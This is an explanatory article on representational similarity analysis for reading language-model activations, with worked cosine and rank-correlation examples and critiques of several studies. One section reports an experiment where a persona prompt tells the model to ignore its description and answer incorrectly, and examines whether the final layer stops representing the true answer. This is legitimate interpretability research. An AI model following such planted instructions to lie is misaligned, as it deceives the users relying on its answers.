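# Representational similarity analysis of large language models: reading internal representations without fitting a classifier

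## How representational similarity analysis reads a language model

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similarly a brain or an artificial neural network encodes different inputs. An investigator presents a set of inputs, records the internal activity each one produces, and makes a table of how similar the activity is for every pair of inputs. The investigator then correlates this table with a second one over the same inputs, which may come from a hypothesis, human behaviour, brain recordings or another network. A high correlation means that pairs of inputs that are more similar in one table tend to be more similar in the other.

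RSA comes from neuroscience, but researchers now also use it to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Here the inputs are pieces of text, and the activity consists of the numbers the model computes while turning a prompt into an answer. A typical question is whether prompts that share some property, such as asking for the opposite of a word, produce similar numbers inside the model even when their wording differs.

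### Tokens, layers, heads and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Almost all current models are transformers, which do this in a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, write the step for the last token of a prompt as a sum:

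h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + MLP(ℓ) + Σⱼ a(ℓ, j)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, MLP(ℓ) is the output of a small feed-forward network in that layer, and a(ℓ, j) is the output of attention head j. Attention heads run in parallel within a layer and move information between token positions, while the feed-forward network processes each position separately. Interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as the model's central communication channel.

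An activation is the list of numbers that a layer or head produces for a given input. A single prompt yields many activations, one for each layer and each head at each token position.

Some attention heads have identifiable functions. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes an early large-scale study of BERT, a language model from 2018, in which some heads attended to the direct objects of verbs and others to the determiners of nouns. It also describes induction heads, which complete patterns through a composition of two heads. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, this mechanism makes B more likely to be predicted as the next token.

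Pattern completion of this kind is one proposed explanation for in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Decoding In-Context Learning* with a task from school mathematics. A prompt lists points on a line, such as (0.86, 22.2), (0.44, 13.8) and (0.63, 17.6), and then gives only the first coordinate of another point, 0.49. The line has slope 20 and crosses the vertical axis at 5, so the missing number is 14.8. Two points determine a line, and each further point is an extra example. The two models in the study made smaller errors as the number of points grew. Since their weights stayed the same, the improvement must come from what the layers computed from the longer prompt, which can be studied through the activations.

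A model's internal representations can't be understood by looking at them directly. A layer of a large model produces thousands of unlabeled numbers for each token. Labeling them one at a time doesn't work either, because many units are polysemantic. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) explains that a single neuron often activates for several unrelated features. A property can also lie in the combined pattern of many units without showing in any single one. Neuroscientists have long assumed the same about brains. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) write that the pattern across a population of neurons carries content, rather than the single cell.

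### Comparing systems that have no units in common

Brain researchers also had difficulty testing computational models of the brain against recordings of real brains, because the two come in different units. A model of vision might have thousands of artificial neurons, while a brain scan measures activity in voxels, small cubes of tissue. To compare the two directly, researchers have to decide which artificial neuron corresponds to which voxel, and there is no natural way to match them. The same problem arises when comparing two people, a monkey and a human, or two ways of recording the same brain. Researchers can estimate a mapping from data, but Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that this generally takes a separate experiment.

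In *Representational similarity analysis*, the paper that named the method, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing systems without matching their individual units. For each system, the researcher measures how dissimilar the activity patterns are for every pair of stimuli and enters the values in a matrix. The matrix has one row and one column per stimulus, regardless of how many neurons, voxels or artificial units make up the patterns. Two matrices over the same stimuli therefore have the same shape, so the researcher can correlate them. Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated this on brain scans of people looking at objects, relating activity in early visual cortex and in a face-selective region to computational models of widely varying complexity.

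The tutorial *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* introduces the idea by comparing two cities, Madison in Wisconsin and São Paulo. Their layouts could be similar even though São Paulo is far larger, but laying one map over the other would not show this. Instead, one could list the distances between the town hall, the main station, the university and the airport in each city, then check whether the pairs that are far apart in Madison are also far apart in São Paulo. This comparison does not require matching individual streets between the cities.

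Geometrically, each unit is an axis of a space, so a layer with 4,000 units defines a space of 4,000 dimensions. The activity pattern for one input is a point in that space, and similar patterns lie close together. A dissimilarity matrix records the distances between the points but not their positions along the axes. Kriegeskorte and Kievit write that it shows which distinctions between stimuli a population code "honors and which it disregards".

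The idea behind RSA is older than the method. Psychologists call it second-order isomorphism, meaning that a mental representation need not resemble the thing it stands for, but the relations among representations may mirror the relations among the things. For example, the thought of a square need not be square, as long as it is closer to the thought of a rectangle than to that of a circle. *The topology of representational geometry* credits the idea to Shepard and Chipman. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) traces RSA both to this idea and to multidimensional scaling, which psychologists used to map mental representations from people's behaviour. *Blackbox meets blackbox* (2019), an early application of RSA to neural language models, also cites work by Laakso and Cottrell from 2000 that compared artificial networks by their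 internal similarities. The 2008 paper added a common framework for brain data, behaviour and models, and *The topology of representational geometry* counts over 3,300 citations to it.

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, in *Representational models*, describe the data as a table with one row per input and one column per unit. RSA compares the rows, so it disregards which unit does what and cannot distinguish a property represented in a handful of units from one spread over thousands. They write that whether this is a strength or a weakness depends on the level of description the researcher cares about. It hardly matters when testing whether a layer keeps lines of different slope apart, but RSA is the wrong tool for finding which neuron represents the slope, at least when applied to a whole layer.

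### The procedure

The first step is to choose the inputs, because RSA can only detect a property that varies across them. Yousefi and colleagues wrote 256 prompts about 16 different lines, so that many pairs of prompts shared a slope and many did not. Opiełka and colleagues used seven relations between words, including antonym, synonym and cause–effect. They expressed each relation as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English, with 50 prompts for each combination and 1,050 in total. They used every relation in every format because, if all the antonym prompts were multiple choice and all the synonym prompts open-ended, a head that responded only to the layout of the question would look exactly like one that encoded the relation.

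The researcher runs each prompt through the model and records the activation of the component under study. This requires access to the model's internals, so Yousefi and colleagues used two openly available models, Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) and Vicuna (13 billion), and analysed whole layers. Other studies analyse individual attention heads. A layer mixes the outputs of its heads before passing them on, so *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) records them just before the mixing, when they are still in separate blocks, and gets one vector for each head.

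A prompt of n tokens produces n activation vectors at any one component, but the analysis needs a single vector for the whole prompt, called the prompt vector. Yousefi and colleagues obtained it by pooling, which meant taking either the maximum or the average of each of the d dimensions across all the tokens. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* instead uses the vector at the final position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. Some studies also standardise the vectors at this stage so that a few dimensions with very large values do not dominate the rest.

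Next come the similarities. The usual measure for language models is the cosine of the angle between two prompt vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where the length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in u. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths makes the cosine depend only on direction, so doubling every number in u does not change it.

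N prompts make N(N−1)/2 different pairs, which is 32,640 for the 256 line prompts and 550,725 for the 1,050 word-relation prompts. The cosines go into an N-by-N similarity matrix, with the cosine of prompts i and j in row i and column j. The matrix is symmetric and has ones on the diagonal, where each prompt is compared with itself. Neuroscientists generally use a dissimilarity matrix instead, which has zeros on the diagonal. Their traditional measure of dissimilarity is one minus the Pearson correlation between two activity patterns. The Pearson correlation of two vectors is their cosine after subtracting each vector's own mean from it. Researchers can use either kind of matrix, provided that both sides of the comparison use the same kind, because correlating a similarity matrix with a dissimilarity matrix flips the sign of the result.

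In the basic case, the second matrix in the comparison is a hypothesis matrix, which researchers write before looking at the activations. It shows which pairs of prompts should be alike if the model represents a given property. For the line task, Yousefi and colleagues entered 1 where two prompts described lines of the same slope and 0 everywhere else. A hypothesis matrix can also include intermediate values. In a second task, they asked the models what a named person was doing, and one of their matrices held 1 for two prompts that matched in both person and activity, 0.5 if they matched in only one, and 0 if they matched in neither.

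The last step reduces the two matrices to a single number. The researcher takes the entries on one side of the diagonal, writes them out as a list for each matrix, and correlates the lists. The other side only repeats the same pairs. The diagonal has to go because it would flatter the result: every prompt is identical to itself in both matrices, whatever the model does, and those guaranteed agreements would push the correlation up. Write sₖ for the similarity of pair k and hₖ for the matching entry in the hypothesis matrix, with s̄ and h̄ for their averages over all pairs. The Pearson correlation is then

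r = Σ (sₖ − s̄)(hₖ − h̄) / √[ Σ (sₖ − s̄)² · Σ (hₖ − h̄)² ]

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a straight line relates the two lists. The Spearman correlation, usually written ρ, is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks, where the smallest value in each list becomes 1, the next becomes 2 and so on, and equal values get the average of the ranks they jointly occupy. It measures only how well the order of the pairs agrees between the lists. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations in general because a hypothesis seldom predicts more than an order. For example, a researcher may expect two antonym prompts to be more alike than an antonym prompt and a synonym prompt without knowing by how much.

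Yousefi and colleagues call the correlation between a model's similarity matrix and a hypothesis matrix the *hypothesis alignment*. Advocates call RSA parameter-free because computing this correlation doesn't involve fitting weights to labelled data. The analyst still has to choose the component, the pooling method, the similarity measure, the type of correlation and the significance test.

### What the similarity matrix can be compared with

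Hypothesis matrices are easy to write, and one similarity matrix can be compared with any number of them. Opiełka and colleagues wrote one that marked pairs of prompts sharing a relation and another that marked pairs sharing a question type. They scored every attention head against the first matrix. They then summed the outputs of selected heads to get one vector per prompt, and compared the similarities among these vectors with both matrices. The two scores together show whether the summed vectors group prompts more by meaning or by form. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* adds a third kind of matrix, for the alphabet in which a problem appears.

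Sometimes it helps to view the similarity matrix as an image before reducing it to a number. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) does this to study how a model keeps track of which items belong together in a list of pairs. It tests whether certain heads encode the position of a pair in the list or the identity of the word the prompt asks about. The experiment used 20 problems, each in two versions with the same tokens and the same final word. The pair containing that word comes first in one version and second in the other. The 40 prompts are sorted so that all the "first" versions precede all the "second" ones. If a head encodes position, the matrix shows two square blocks of high similarity, one for each group. If it encodes the word, the matrix shows a diagonal stripe across the two groups, because each prompt resembles the other version of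 the same problem. The heads that the study assigned to an early stage of the computation showed strong blocks. Those assigned to a later stage showed both the blocks and the stripe, so they contained both kinds of information.

Researchers can derive comparison matrices from behaviour and brain recordings instead of devising them. For behaviour, Nili and colleagues list people's judgements of how dissimilar two objects are, how often people confuse them, and their reaction times in telling them apart. The items compared can also be dimensions of meaning rather than prompts or pictures. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) used ten such dimensions, on which humans and several language models had rated 766 words. For each human or machine rater, the analysis computed how dissimilar every two dimensions were across the words.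 This gave a ten-by-ten matrix with 45 distinct pairs for each rater, and Spearman correlations between the matrices show which raters' ratings have a similar structure.

RSA can also compare two networks, or two layers of the same model. *Blackbox meets blackbox* compared neural language models with each other and with brain scans. It also compared each model with itself, keeping the inputs the same while varying the amount of preceding text. If the similarity matrix hardly changed as the context grew, the model's representations depended little on context. This use of RSA needs no hypothesis about what the model represents, but it doesn't provide one either. Researchers can find that two layers agree closely on which sentences are similar without knowing why.

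### Four prompts worked through by hand

Take four prompts from the line task. Prompts 1 and 2 describe lines of one slope, prompts 3 and 4 lines of another. Suppose that the layer has only two units, and that the prompt vectors are

prompt 1: (2, 1)  
prompt 2: (1, 2)  
prompt 3: (−2, −1)  
prompt 4: (−1, −2)

Each vector has length √5, since 2² + 1² = 5, so the denominator of every cosine is √5 × √5 = 5. For prompts 1 and 2, the dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 and the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. For prompts 1 and 3, the dot product is −4 − 1 = −5 and the cosine is −1. For prompts 1 and 4, the dot product is −2 − 2 = −4 and the cosine is −0.8. The remaining three cosines are calculated the same way. The hypothesis matrix has 1 for the two pairs with a common slope and 0 for the other four.

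| Pair | Cosine | Hypothesis | Rank of cosine | Rank of hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.8 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 3–4 | 0.8 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1–4 | −0.8 | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2–3 | −0.8 | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1–3 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2–4 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The cosines average −1/3 and the hypothesis entries average 1/3. Putting the deviations from these averages into the Pearson formula gives 2.267 in the numerator and √(3.893 × 1.333) = 2.278 in the denominator, so r is about 0.99. When the hypothesis matrix contains only ones and zeros, r is the average similarity of the same-slope pairs (0.8) minus that of the different-slope pairs (−0.9), rescaled by the overall spread of the similarities and by the share of pairs that the hypothesis marks with 1. Here r is slightly below 1 because similarity varies among the different-slope pairs.

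Spearman's ρ uses the ranks in the last two columns, which average 3.5 in each. The products of the deviations from that average add up to 12. The squared deviations add up to 16 for the cosines and 12 for the hypothesis, so ρ = 12/√(16 × 12), or about 0.87.

That is a noticeable drop for a layer that separates the two slopes perfectly. It comes from ties in the hypothesis matrix, which gives all four different-slope pairs the same value and so the same rank of 2.5. The activations put two of those pairs at −0.8 and two at −1. This split lowers the Spearman correlation, even though the hypothesis doesn't specify any order among these pairs. To reach 1, the layer would have to give all different-slope pairs exactly the same cosine, and likewise all same-slope pairs, which real activations never do.

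With real data the effect is larger. If no two similarities are exactly equal and the hypothesis assigns 1 to a share p of a large number of pairs, even a perfect separation reaches a Spearman correlation of only about √(3p(1−p)), which is never more than 0.87. Opiełka and colleagues used seven relations with 150 prompts for each, so about 14 per cent of the pairs share a relation and the maximum is roughly 0.60. A head that scored 0.5 there would be doing very well, although a reader who assumed a maximum of 1 would underrate it.

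Spearman also tends to favour a coarse hypothesis with many ties over a finer one that predicts a full ordering, because ties shrink its denominator. Nili and colleagues therefore recommend another rank correlation, Kendall's τ-a, whenever a candidate hypothesis predicts ties. Van den Bosch and colleagues prefer ρ-a, a variant of Spearman that gives the average value from breaking ties at random and is much quicker to compute than τ-a. For the four prompts, ρ-a is 0.69. The same six similarities therefore yield 0.99, 0.87 or 0.69, depending on the coefficient, so figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same one.

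The example also shows how RSA avoids the correspondence problem. A second layer, in the same model or a different one, might have three units instead of two and represent the four prompts as (5, 4, 2), (4, 5, −2), (−5, −4, −2) and (−4, −5, 2). None of these units behaves like either unit in the first layer, and there is no obvious way to pair them. Each vector has a squared length of 45, and the dot product of the first two is 20 + 20 − 4 = 36, so their cosine is 36/45 = 0.8, the same as in the first layer. The other five cosines also match. The two similarity matrices are therefore identical, their correlation is exactly 1, and RSA treats the layers as having the same geometry.

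Researchers have two other main ways to find out what a model represents. They can fit a probe, a classifier or regression that learns from labelled examples to predict a property such as the slope directly from the activations. They can also intervene on the model, for instance by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes.

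## The case for comparing activations without fitting a classifier

In their 2023 study using the line prompts, Yousefi, Betthauser, Hasanbeig, Millière and Momennejad argued for RSA over both probes and causal interventions. They objected that a trained probe may learn spurious correlations or memorise its training data, so its accuracy may partly reflect the classifier instead of the language model. RSA works directly on the activations and requires no training. They also judged that automated searches for the circuits inside a model, which rely on causal interventions, were "not yet viable for models with tens of billions of parameters", whereas they ran RSA on a model with 70 billion.

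They conceded that probes may be more accurate than RSA, and they trained their own probes on the same activations. They also called intervention-based research promising for testing causal claims and offered RSA as complementary evidence.

### Memorisation and spurious correlation

A classifier can memorise its training prompts because activations contain so many numbers. Each layer of Llama-2 70B produces 8,192 per token. To sort prompts into eight classes, logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, fits one weight for every number and class plus a constant for each class, or 65,544 parameters in total. With only 256 training prompts, it can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so perfect accuracy on those prompts is uninformative.

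Researchers score a probe on prompts left out of training to check whether it has memorised individual prompts. This doesn't rule out a spurious correlation that also holds in the left-out prompts. For example, a probe trained to predict a line's slope could rely on the size of the numbers in the prompt, because steep lines tend to produce larger numbers than flat ones. It could then do well on new prompts even if the activations don't represent slope itself.

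RSA removes the first danger because it has no weights that could store the labels, but it doesn't remove the second. If steep lines produce larger numbers, prompts with the same slope will tend to contain numbers of similar size, and a layer that encodes only size will align with the slope hypothesis. Carefully designed prompts can break this correlation, but they protect a probe just as well.

In the review *Probing Classifiers*, which Yousefi and colleagues cite, Belinkov (2021) makes a narrower claim for RSA and other methods that infer a property without learning new parameters. He writes that they avoid "some of the issues about what the probe learns". He also reports that memorisation is mainly a problem for non-linear probes. Yousefi and colleagues used logistic regression, which is linear, so memorisation is less of a concern for their probe than for more complex ones.

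In their survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi, Sukidi and colleagues (2025) write that RSA enables the classification of task components "without parameterized probes". Strictly speaking, RSA doesn't classify anything, because it gives one correlation for a whole set of prompts, whereas a probe assigns a label to each prompt.

### The slopes of lines

The 16 lines had eight different slopes, and each prompt listed between two and eight points. Yousefi and colleagues could therefore test whether a layer separated the slopes better as the number of points grew. If the prompts are spread evenly, about 12 per cent of the pairs of prompts (3,968 of 32,640) share a slope.

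The main analysis used max pooling and standardised the prompt vectors. It measured alignment with the same-slope matrix at five depths in each model, from the first layer to the last. A logistic-regression probe was also trained to predict the slope from the prompt vectors.

As the number of points increased, hypothesis alignment rose in both models, in every layer tested except the first. Probe accuracy followed the same pattern, and the error in the models' answers fell. These results appear only in charts, which show the direction of the changes more clearly than their size.

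When Yousefi and colleagues averaged over the tokens instead of taking the maximum, alignment still increased with more points in both models, though it was generally lower for Vicuna. The probe's accuracy also increased with averaged vectors from Vicuna.

The agreement between RSA and the probe is useful because the two methods can fail in different ways. If the probe had only memorised its training prompts, there would be no reason to expect higher RSA alignment, since RSA involves no training. An oddity of the cosine measure would not make a logistic regression more accurate. But both methods used the same prompts, so another property that varied with slope in those prompts could have misled both.

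A second probe, trained to predict where each line crosses the vertical axis, also improved with more points, but only slightly. The link between representation and answer is therefore less direct than the slope results suggest. A model that calculated the missing coordinate from the line's equation would need both the slope and the intercept, so a clearer representation of slope couldn't by itself explain the smaller errors.

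### Shared digits as an alternative explanation

Longer prompts about the same line might look more alike simply because they contain more of the same numbers. In a sample prompt from the study's appendix, the points begin (0.83, 0.0) and (0.28, 0.0). The line is horizontal, so each point adds another 0.0 to any prompt about it.

Pooling could turn this overlap into rising alignment even if the model computed nothing about slope. Suppose that each point contributes a vector with two parts of equal variance, one that depends on the line and one that is random. Averaging over k points leaves the first part unchanged and divides the variance of the second by k. With standardised vectors of many dimensions, the cosine between two prompts about the same line is then roughly

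1 / (1 + 1/k)

The similarity between prompts about lines with the same slope is 0.67 with two points and 0.89 with eight, while the similarity between prompts about unrelated lines stays near 0. Same-slope pairs therefore stand out more as the number of points, k, grows, because a larger sample gives a less noisy estimate of the numbers on the line.

Alignment stayed flat in the first layer, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. First-layer activations are closest to the tokens themselves and are pooled in the same way as those in later layers, so if overlapping digits and longer prompts were enough to raise alignment, it should have risen there too. The later layers' processing must also contribute.

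But that processing may not involve slope. Llama-2 and Vicuna split numbers into single digits, so later layers have to combine the digits to represent a number such as 22.2. A later layer could represent the size of the numbers without relating one coordinate to the other. On a line with slope 20, the second coordinate rises by 20 as the first goes from 0 to 1, while on a horizontal line it never changes. A layer that represented only the size and spread of the second coordinates would separate these lines, and more points would help.

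Taking the maximum may also hide digit overlap in the first layer. A prompt with eight points contains most of the ten digits, whichever line it describes. The maximum depends on the largest value in each dimension, not on how often a digit occurs, so first-layer vectors for different lines could be similar even when digit frequencies differ. Averaging preserves more of those differences, so averaged first-layer vectors would be a better test.

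A stricter comparison could use the existing prompts but drop same-slope pairs that come from the same line, since these are the most likely to have numbers in common. If each slope belongs to two lines, this would remove 1,920 of the 3,968 same-slope pairs and leave 2,048 from lines with different y-intercepts. An even better control would shuffle the second coordinates within each prompt, so that the prompt kept all its numbers but its points no longer lay on a line. If alignment with the original slopes rose just as much as before, the numbers would be enough to explain the rise.

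An analyst can also write a hypothesis matrix for the rival explanation. *Beyond Language* (2026) does this in a study of whether models represent a concept the same way in natural language and formal notation. Besides a matrix for shared concepts, it tests one for shared surface form and one for structural differences between the inputs, including their token counts and how often they repeat tokens. For the line prompts, the analyst could write one matrix for digit overlap and another for number size. If the slope matrix still predicted the similarities after the analyst controlled for both, digit overlap and number size would be much less plausible explanations.

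### People and their activities

The second task in the 2023 study was reading comprehension. In one sample prompt for Llama-2, Oliver is sleeping, Ileana is walking the dog and Fred is reading a book. Joseph is doing the same thing as Oliver, and he carpools to work with Ileana. The model has to say what Joseph is doing. The correct answer is sleeping, and the sentence about carpooling is a distractor that links Joseph to Ileana instead of Oliver.

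Yousefi and colleagues compared prompts without an example to prompts that began with one solved example about another set of sentences. This before-and-after design has an advantage over the line task, where each extra point gives more information about the line itself. A solved example about other sentences doesn't reveal what Joseph is doing, so it can only help the model handle the question better.

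They tested the change against three hypothesis matrices. The activity matrix marked pairs of prompts with the same correct activity, and the name matrix marked pairs that asked about the same person. The combined matrix used both criteria, with 0.5 for pairs that matched on only one. In Vicuna, alignment with all three matrices rose significantly after the example was added. In Llama-2, it rose significantly for the activity and combined matrices but not for the name matrix.

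The results by layer were more mixed. Yousefi and colleagues measured alignment with the combined matrix at five layers, using a significance threshold of p < 0.01. Alignment rose consistently and significantly in Vicuna's intermediate layers, but in Llama-2 it rose significantly only at layer 60.

Part of the difference between the models may come from the prompts. In the samples, Llama-2's prompts carry the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" with or without an example, while Vicuna's have them only when there is an example. The Vicuna comparison therefore changes the format as well as adding an example, and either change could have affected the activations. The Llama-2 comparison keeps these labels constant, and its effects were more limited.

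The models also answered more accurately with an example. The appendix reports the improvement as t-statistics, which divide the difference in accuracy by its standard error. For Llama-2 they were 4.97 on prompts built from two simple statements and 4.18 on prompts built from three. For Vicuna they were 4.56 and 2.10. The accuracies appear only in charts.

Yousefi and colleagues also used a method they call *attention ratio analysis* to measure how much the models attended to the relevant part of the prompt. They divided the response tokens' attention to the informative sentences by those tokens' attention to the whole prompt. The ratio rose after one example, most strongly in the middle layers, and answers tended to be more accurate when the ratio was higher.

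### Alignment under truthful and deceptive instructions

The appendix gives exact correlations for a further experiment with names and activities. Some prompts were plain, while others introduced a persona called Hannah, who is "always factual and concise". A deceptive version then told the model to ignore that description and said that Hannah always answers incorrectly. Yousefi and colleagues took the maximum across the tokens in the final layer and used Spearman correlations. The table gives the alignment before and after they added one solved example.

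| Model and prompt | Activity | Name | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, plain | 0.022 → 0.138 | 0.060 → 0.088 | 0.033 → 0.126 |
| Llama-2, truthful | 0.070 → 0.082 | 0.043 → 0.558 | 0.054 → 0.436 |
| Llama-2, deceptive | 0.055 → 0.017 | 0.066 → 0.342 | 0.059 → 0.245 |
| Vicuna, plain | 0.053 → 0.190 | 0.040 → 0.073 | 0.041 → 0.164 |
| Vicuna, truthful | 0.042 → 0.177 | 0.039 → 0.558 | 0.032 → 0.506 |
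| Vicuna, deceptive | 0.040 → 0.040 | 0.061 → 0.176 | 0.046 → 0.135 |

The plain prompts provide some of the best evidence in the study that shared words don't explain the results. Each full sample prompt mentions the same ten people and the same ten activities, and only the question and the pairing of people with activities differ. Two prompts with the same correct activity therefore have no more activity words in common than any other two. The solved example is also the same in every sample, so it can't make some pairs of prompts overlap more than others. Even so, alignment with the activity matrix rose from 0.022 to 0.138 in Llama-2 and from 0.053 to 0.190 in Vicuna.

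These correlations are modest, even allowing for ties, which lower the maximum possible Spearman correlation. If each of the ten activities is the correct answer equally often, about 10 per cent of the pairs match and the maximum is roughly 0.52. Vicuna's 0.190 is a little over a third of that.

With the persona instructions, alignment increased mostly for names. The name appears in the question, so a layer can group prompts by name without computing the answer. For Llama-2 on truthful prompts, alignment with activities barely changed, from 0.070 to 0.082, while alignment with names rose from 0.043 to 0.558. The combined figure also rose, to 0.436, and someone who saw only that figure could easily overestimate how much better the layer represented the correct activity.

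There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.558. The appendix gives 0.5584 for both models, and two different models are unlikely to agree to four decimal places. The value is also too high if the prompts ask about ten names equally often, because the Spearman correlation could then be at most about 0.52. One of the entries may be a copying error, or the prompts may ask about some names more often than others.

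On deceptive prompts, Llama-2's alignment with the correct activity fell from 0.055 to 0.017. This is weak evidence that the model stopped representing the true answer when told to lie, because the starting value was already very low and Vicuna's alignment hardly changed under the same instruction. A hypothesis matrix for the activity that the model named could show whether the final layer had shifted from the correct answer to the false one.

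The p-values overstate the evidence for some of these small correlations. The appendix gives p = 0.0249 for the correlation of 0.022, which is consistent with a test that treats about 10,000 similarities as independent observations. They aren't independent, because each prompt appears in many pairs, and an unusual activation for one prompt shifts all of its similarities together.

### Alignment and the models' answers

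Yousefi and colleagues report that changes in the activations accompanied improvements in behaviour. One would expect this if the models used the better representations to answer, but it doesn't establish that they did. Adding points to a line prompt could improve the answers through one process and increase alignment through another, and the two would still rise together.

Alignment is also of limited practical use as a predictor of behaviour because it describes a whole set of prompts. An analyst can't calculate it for one prompt and check whether the model answered that prompt correctly. In the line task, alignment can be compared with behaviour only across the few steps from two points to eight. The attention ratio can be calculated for each prompt, and in the experiment with personas it was generally higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones. But an easy prompt might produce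 both focused attention and a correct answer without one causing the other.

Belinkov writes that a probe can find a property in the activations without showing that the property is involved in the model's predictions. RSA has the same limitation even though it fits no classifier, because it also measures only what is present in the activations.

Yousefi and colleagues gave the models the same points in up to five random orders and found that the errors changed with the order. The slope, the digits and the number of points stayed the same, so they could not explain the differences in error. The researchers analysed only the answers in this experiment. A tighter test would also check whether orders with higher alignment produced smaller errors. If so, prompt length and shared digits could not explain the link between alignment and behaviour. To show that the model uses its representation of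 slope, though, a researcher would have to change that representation and see whether the answer changes.

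## What the method has found across context, training and behaviour

Yousefi and colleagues compared activations with hypothesis matrices they had written by hand. Other researchers have used RSA to study how context changes a model's representations, when linguistic structure appears during training, and how closely a model's answers reflect its activations.

### Adding context

In *Blackbox meets blackbox*, Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues compared a model with itself, a method they call representational stability analysis. They recorded the vector for each word of a *Harry Potter* chapter several times, first for the word alone, then with the earlier words of its sentence, then with more and more of the preceding sentences.

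Two of the models, ELMo and GoogleLM, were LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and carries a running state forward. Their first layer was less sensitive to context than their second, and adding text beyond about three sentences made almost no difference. In BERT, a transformer, every added sentence changed the matrix, and the first layer was more sensitive to context than the last.

A labelled classifier poorly suits this question because the question isn't about any particular property. Abnar and colleagues treat sensitivity to context as an imperfect sign of deeper processing, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Sensitivity can also have shallower explanations. For example, BERT adds a code for each token's position to its input, so placing text in front of a word also changes the word's position code, which could account for some of the sensitivity in the first layer.

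*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar comparison to models that write out their reasoning before answering. It correlates the matrices for intact and corrupted reasoning, and interprets a high correlation in later layers as a sign that the reasoning steps no longer matter to the computation. But a corruption that rotated all the vectors together would also leave their similarities largely unchanged, so this interpretation needs support from the model's answers.

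### Which other words a vector reflects

In *Picking BERT's Brain*, Lepori and McCoy (2020) examined whether BERT's vector for a verb reflects the verb's subject more than another noun closer to the verb. In "The doctors by the cars are ugly", for example, the subject of *are* is *doctors*, but *cars* is closer.

They generated 1,863 sentences of this form and took the verb's 768-number vector from BERT's last layer. They compared these with GloVe vectors, which give each word the same 300 numbers in every sentence. For each sentence, they joined the verb's GloVe vector to that of the subject, the nearer noun or, as a baseline, a random noun absent from the sentence. They then correlated BERT's dissimilarity matrix with the matrix from each set of combined vectors, using 100 random samples of 200 sentences.

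The correlation was 0.524 for the subject, 0.478 for the nearer noun and 0.440 for the random noun. The subject was therefore 0.084 above the random-noun baseline, and the nearer noun 0.038 above it. These differences are more informative than the totals because all three comparisons include the verb itself. Similarly, a pronoun's vector matched the noun it referred to better than another noun in the sentence, whichever noun came first.

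RSA made it possible to test a graded hypothesis here. In GloVe, *doctor* is closer to *lawyer* than to *car*, so BERT's matrix fits the hypothesis better if sentences about doctors and lawyers have similar verb vectors. With ordinary class labels, the three nouns would all be equally different.

Lepori and McCoy also trained classifiers on BERT's verb vector joined to the GloVe vector of another word in the sentence, to predict, for instance, whether that word was the subject. None did better than always giving the more common answer. But this design was almost bound to fail, whatever BERT encodes. The classifiers were logistic regressions, which add a score for the verb vector to a score for the other word's vector and so cannot detect whether the two match. Within a sentence, the verb vector adds the same amount for every candidate word, and the grammar allowed any noun in either position.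 A classifier that multiplied entries of the two vectors together would have been a fairer comparison.

The 100 samples use each sentence about eleven times, so the test result (p < 0.001) shows that the ranking is stable within this set of sentences, but not that it would hold for verbs other than *is* and *are*.

### Vocabulary during training

Lepori and McCoy examined BERT after training. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) instead used RSA to follow two models through training, in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*. They studied the embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before the first layer. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so this analysis needs no prompts or pooling.

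The developers of Pythia (12 billion parameters) and OLMo (7 billion) have released checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Papadimitriou and Prince analysed 153 checkpoints of Pythia and 186 of OLMo. At each one, they measured the distances between words and used Kendall's τ to correlate these distances with several descriptions of English.

For meaning, they used human ratings of how similar pairs of words are, taken from WordSim-353 and SimLex-999. People have rated only a small fraction of possible pairs, so the correlations cover those pairs and not a full matrix. In Pythia, the correlation with SimLex came close to its final level within the first 7 per cent of training (10,000 of about 142,000 steps). The results for OLMo were very similar.

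Pythia's final embeddings also distinguished similar words, such as *car* and *truck*, from words that are only related, such as *car* and *road*. They correlated at 0.56 with ratings of similar pairs and at 0.21 with ratings of related pairs, compared with 0.59 and 0.50 for GloVe. RSA can compare these ratings directly with distances between embeddings. An ordinary word classifier can't use them directly, because each rating applies to a pair of words rather than to either word alone.

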